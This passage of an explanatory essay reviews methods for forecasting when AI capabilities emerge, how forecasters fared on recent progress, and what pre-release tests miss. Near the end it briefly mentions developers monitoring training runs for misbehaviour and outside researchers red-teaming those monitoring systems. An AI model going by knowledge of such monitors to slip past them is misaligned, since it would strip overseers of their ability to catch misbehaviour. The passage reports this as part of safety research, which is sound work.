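Forecasting has improved since then. Researchers can sometimes predict when a larger model will pass a test that smaller ones fail, as long as the developer keeps the same training method. They can't yet predict what a new method will do, and a new method caused the clearest jump since GPT-4. People who forecast AI progress have mostly erred by underestimating fast but steady progress, rather than by missing sudden jumps.

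### Predicting when an ability will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to predict an ability before any available model has it. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training on a particular task. It can teach a model to do a task that the original model fails completely, which gives some idea of what a stronger model could do without it. Their method has four steps:

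1. Take several checkpoints of a small model, saved at different points in its training. Given only a few examples in the prompt, all of them do about as well as guessing.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint several times, with a different number of examples each time.
3. Find the pretraining loss at which the fine-tuned models start to beat guessing. The more examples they get, the weaker the model that can do it.
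4. Extend this relationship down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

The formula is

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0), where E = k × log(D)^α + C

- L is the model's pretraining loss, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples.
- E is the loss at which the ability appears. Until L falls below E, the score stays at B, which is roughly the score from guessing.
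- A sets how quickly the score rises after that.
- k, α and C determine how much difference extra examples make.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. The last column below converts their results into time, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year:

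| Task | Increase in compute covered | Equivalent notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

This could help a company that scales up gradually, but a fourfold increase is only two doublings, while the old hundredfold step between GPT generations was almost seven. The method would also need to be more precise for very large models. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a hundredfold increase from Chinchilla's size would lower the loss by only 0.12, so an error of 0.1 could make the prediction nearly useless.

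Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the difficult programming benchmark APPS. Even Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Meta released no Llama 2 model that large, so nobody could check the prediction.

The hint-based method of van Adrichem and colleagues predicts much further ahead, across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's programming score covered the same range. But both hints and fine-tuning require a set of problems with known solutions. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may also work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

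### Predicting one ability from others

Another approach uses the scores of existing models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on common benchmarks. Three numbers captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

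Ruan and colleagues then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the three numbers to performance on a harder task, and tested the curve on stronger models. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent abilities. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the weaker models' results were enough to predict where the scores would rise. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

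They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, even for the largest Llama 3 model, which had about 450 times as much training compute as any model used to fit the curves for those two tasks. But the predictions relied on each new model's scores on the common benchmarks, which nobody can get until the model has been trained. The method is therefore better evidence that abilities are closely related than that people can foresee them.

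Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this problem by predicting a model's general ability from its release date, then using that ability to predict its scores. They tested this method and five others on 38 existing models, using older models to predict the scores of the best newer ones. This method was off by about 8 percentage points, while the best method that started from training compute was off by more than 10. This makes sense if progress comes from better techniques as well as scale, since the release date reflects both.

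But a forecast based on the date assumes that the trend will continue, so it can't predict a break in the trend. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, a few months after the first reasoning models appeared. Their method did not account for the extra computation that these models use when answering, so they warned that the forecasts might be too conservative.

### Warning signs during training

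A developer may also get some notice while a model is training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when small networks would form induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Induction heads depend on another head that forms earlier. Howe's program raised an alarm when that earlier head began to form, and predicted that the new ability would follow 825 to 1,125 training steps later.

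In 30 networks that differed only in their random seeds, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training a network needed to acquire it. An alarm based on the loss ranked the networks equally well but came only 50 steps before the ability, when the change was already under way. Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted period in all 10 networks with a different design, and in 9 of the 10 that learned a different artificial language.

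Howe also designed a language in which the earlier head was useful for another reason. The alarm then went off in all 10 networks that could not learn the ability, so Howe had to add a second condition to prevent this. Using different training settings also changed the delay. Halving the learning rate, for example, made it 2.3 times as long.

These results are encouraging, but they come from tiny networks and an ability whose mechanism researchers had already worked out. The progress measures for grokking had the same limitation. Nobody knows which internal change would come before a model learns to manage a long project, so a developer would not know what to watch for.

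### How well did people predict recent progress?

Around the end of 2025, some METR staff answered an informal poll about how long the best time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The average forecast was a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours (12 respondents) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 respondents). These answers imply a central estimate of slightly more than 20 hours. The latest model at the time had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Over a year, that would grow to about 9 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 22 hours if it doubled every four. The respondents therefore expected the faster trend to continue.

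In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which falls between the two thresholds in the poll. The staff's estimates look good, though one result isn't enough to tell whether their probabilities were right.

The comparison is also imperfect because METR had changed its tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and the new set includes much longer and more open-ended work. The poll's respondents had foreseen this problem and gave roughly a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure. The result also depends on how METR calculates human times. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the November figure rose by the same amount, it would be 35 to 40 hours, and the answer to the second question would change.

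Most other forecasters expected slower progress than this. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, as did the public. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts, several of them made for a forecasting panel in August 2025, were also mostly too low:

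| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
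| When AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024) | 2026 |

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as it predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

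### Missed jumps and underestimated trends

A forecast can be much too low even without a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months, and its score has just risen from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects another 2 points every three months will predict 16% in a year and a half. The actual score will be about 72%, even though the odds kept doubling at the same rate.

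Todd made roughly this mistake and also hesitated over which trend to use. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year but would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. They had not slowed by November, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year.

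Since the start of 2025, people have mostly underestimated a fast trend. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to a straight line, and a forecaster who used the right slope would have done well. FrontierMath may be a partial exception, because models have recently improved more in mathematics than in general ability.

The first reasoning models are the main example of a missed jump. They delivered roughly nine months of progress at once, which nobody could have predicted by extending the earlier trend. Forecasters can recover from such a jump by starting again from the new level. Underestimating a trend is harder to notice, because the error is small at first and keeps growing.

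The forecasts about Millennium Prize problems also failed for another reason. Todd expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights, and partly for that reason gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. Even someone who had predicted the FrontierMath scores correctly might have made this mistake. As Ganguli and colleagues argued, you can know that a model will be better overall without knowing what it will be able to do.

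### What tests before release can miss

Tests of a finished model can reveal a jump that nobody predicted, but only if the testers get the best performance out of the model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with simple software that let it run commands and edit files. It solved about 33% of the problems. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public software built around it. A company that had tested it only with the simple software would have badly underestimated the model, and users could later have seen a jump without any new training.

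Testers also have to think of which abilities to test. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked models to predict whether people who had been arrested would reoffend, a task they think AI should not do. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a program designed for this purpose. It also shared the program's racial bias. Nobody had trained the model for this task, and its developers could easily have released it without knowing it had this ability.

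Tests may also give too little warning. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. His doubt seems right. A test can show that the current model lacks an ability, but to know how close the next one is, testers need a score that rises before the ability appears, and complicated work often has no such score.

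Developers can get more notice by testing models during training. Snell and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar abilities regardless of size, so a checkpoint can stand in for a smaller finished model. In principle, a developer could fine-tune a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a run to predict whether an ability will appear by the end. This method would not predict changes from post-training.

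Between tests, developers monitor how their models behave. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing its monitoring system earlier that year. This monitoring is designed to detect misbehaviour, so it would reveal a new ability only if the model happened to use it.

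Anthropic is also trying a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This gives staff some time to discover unexpected abilities before they use the model to help develop its successor.
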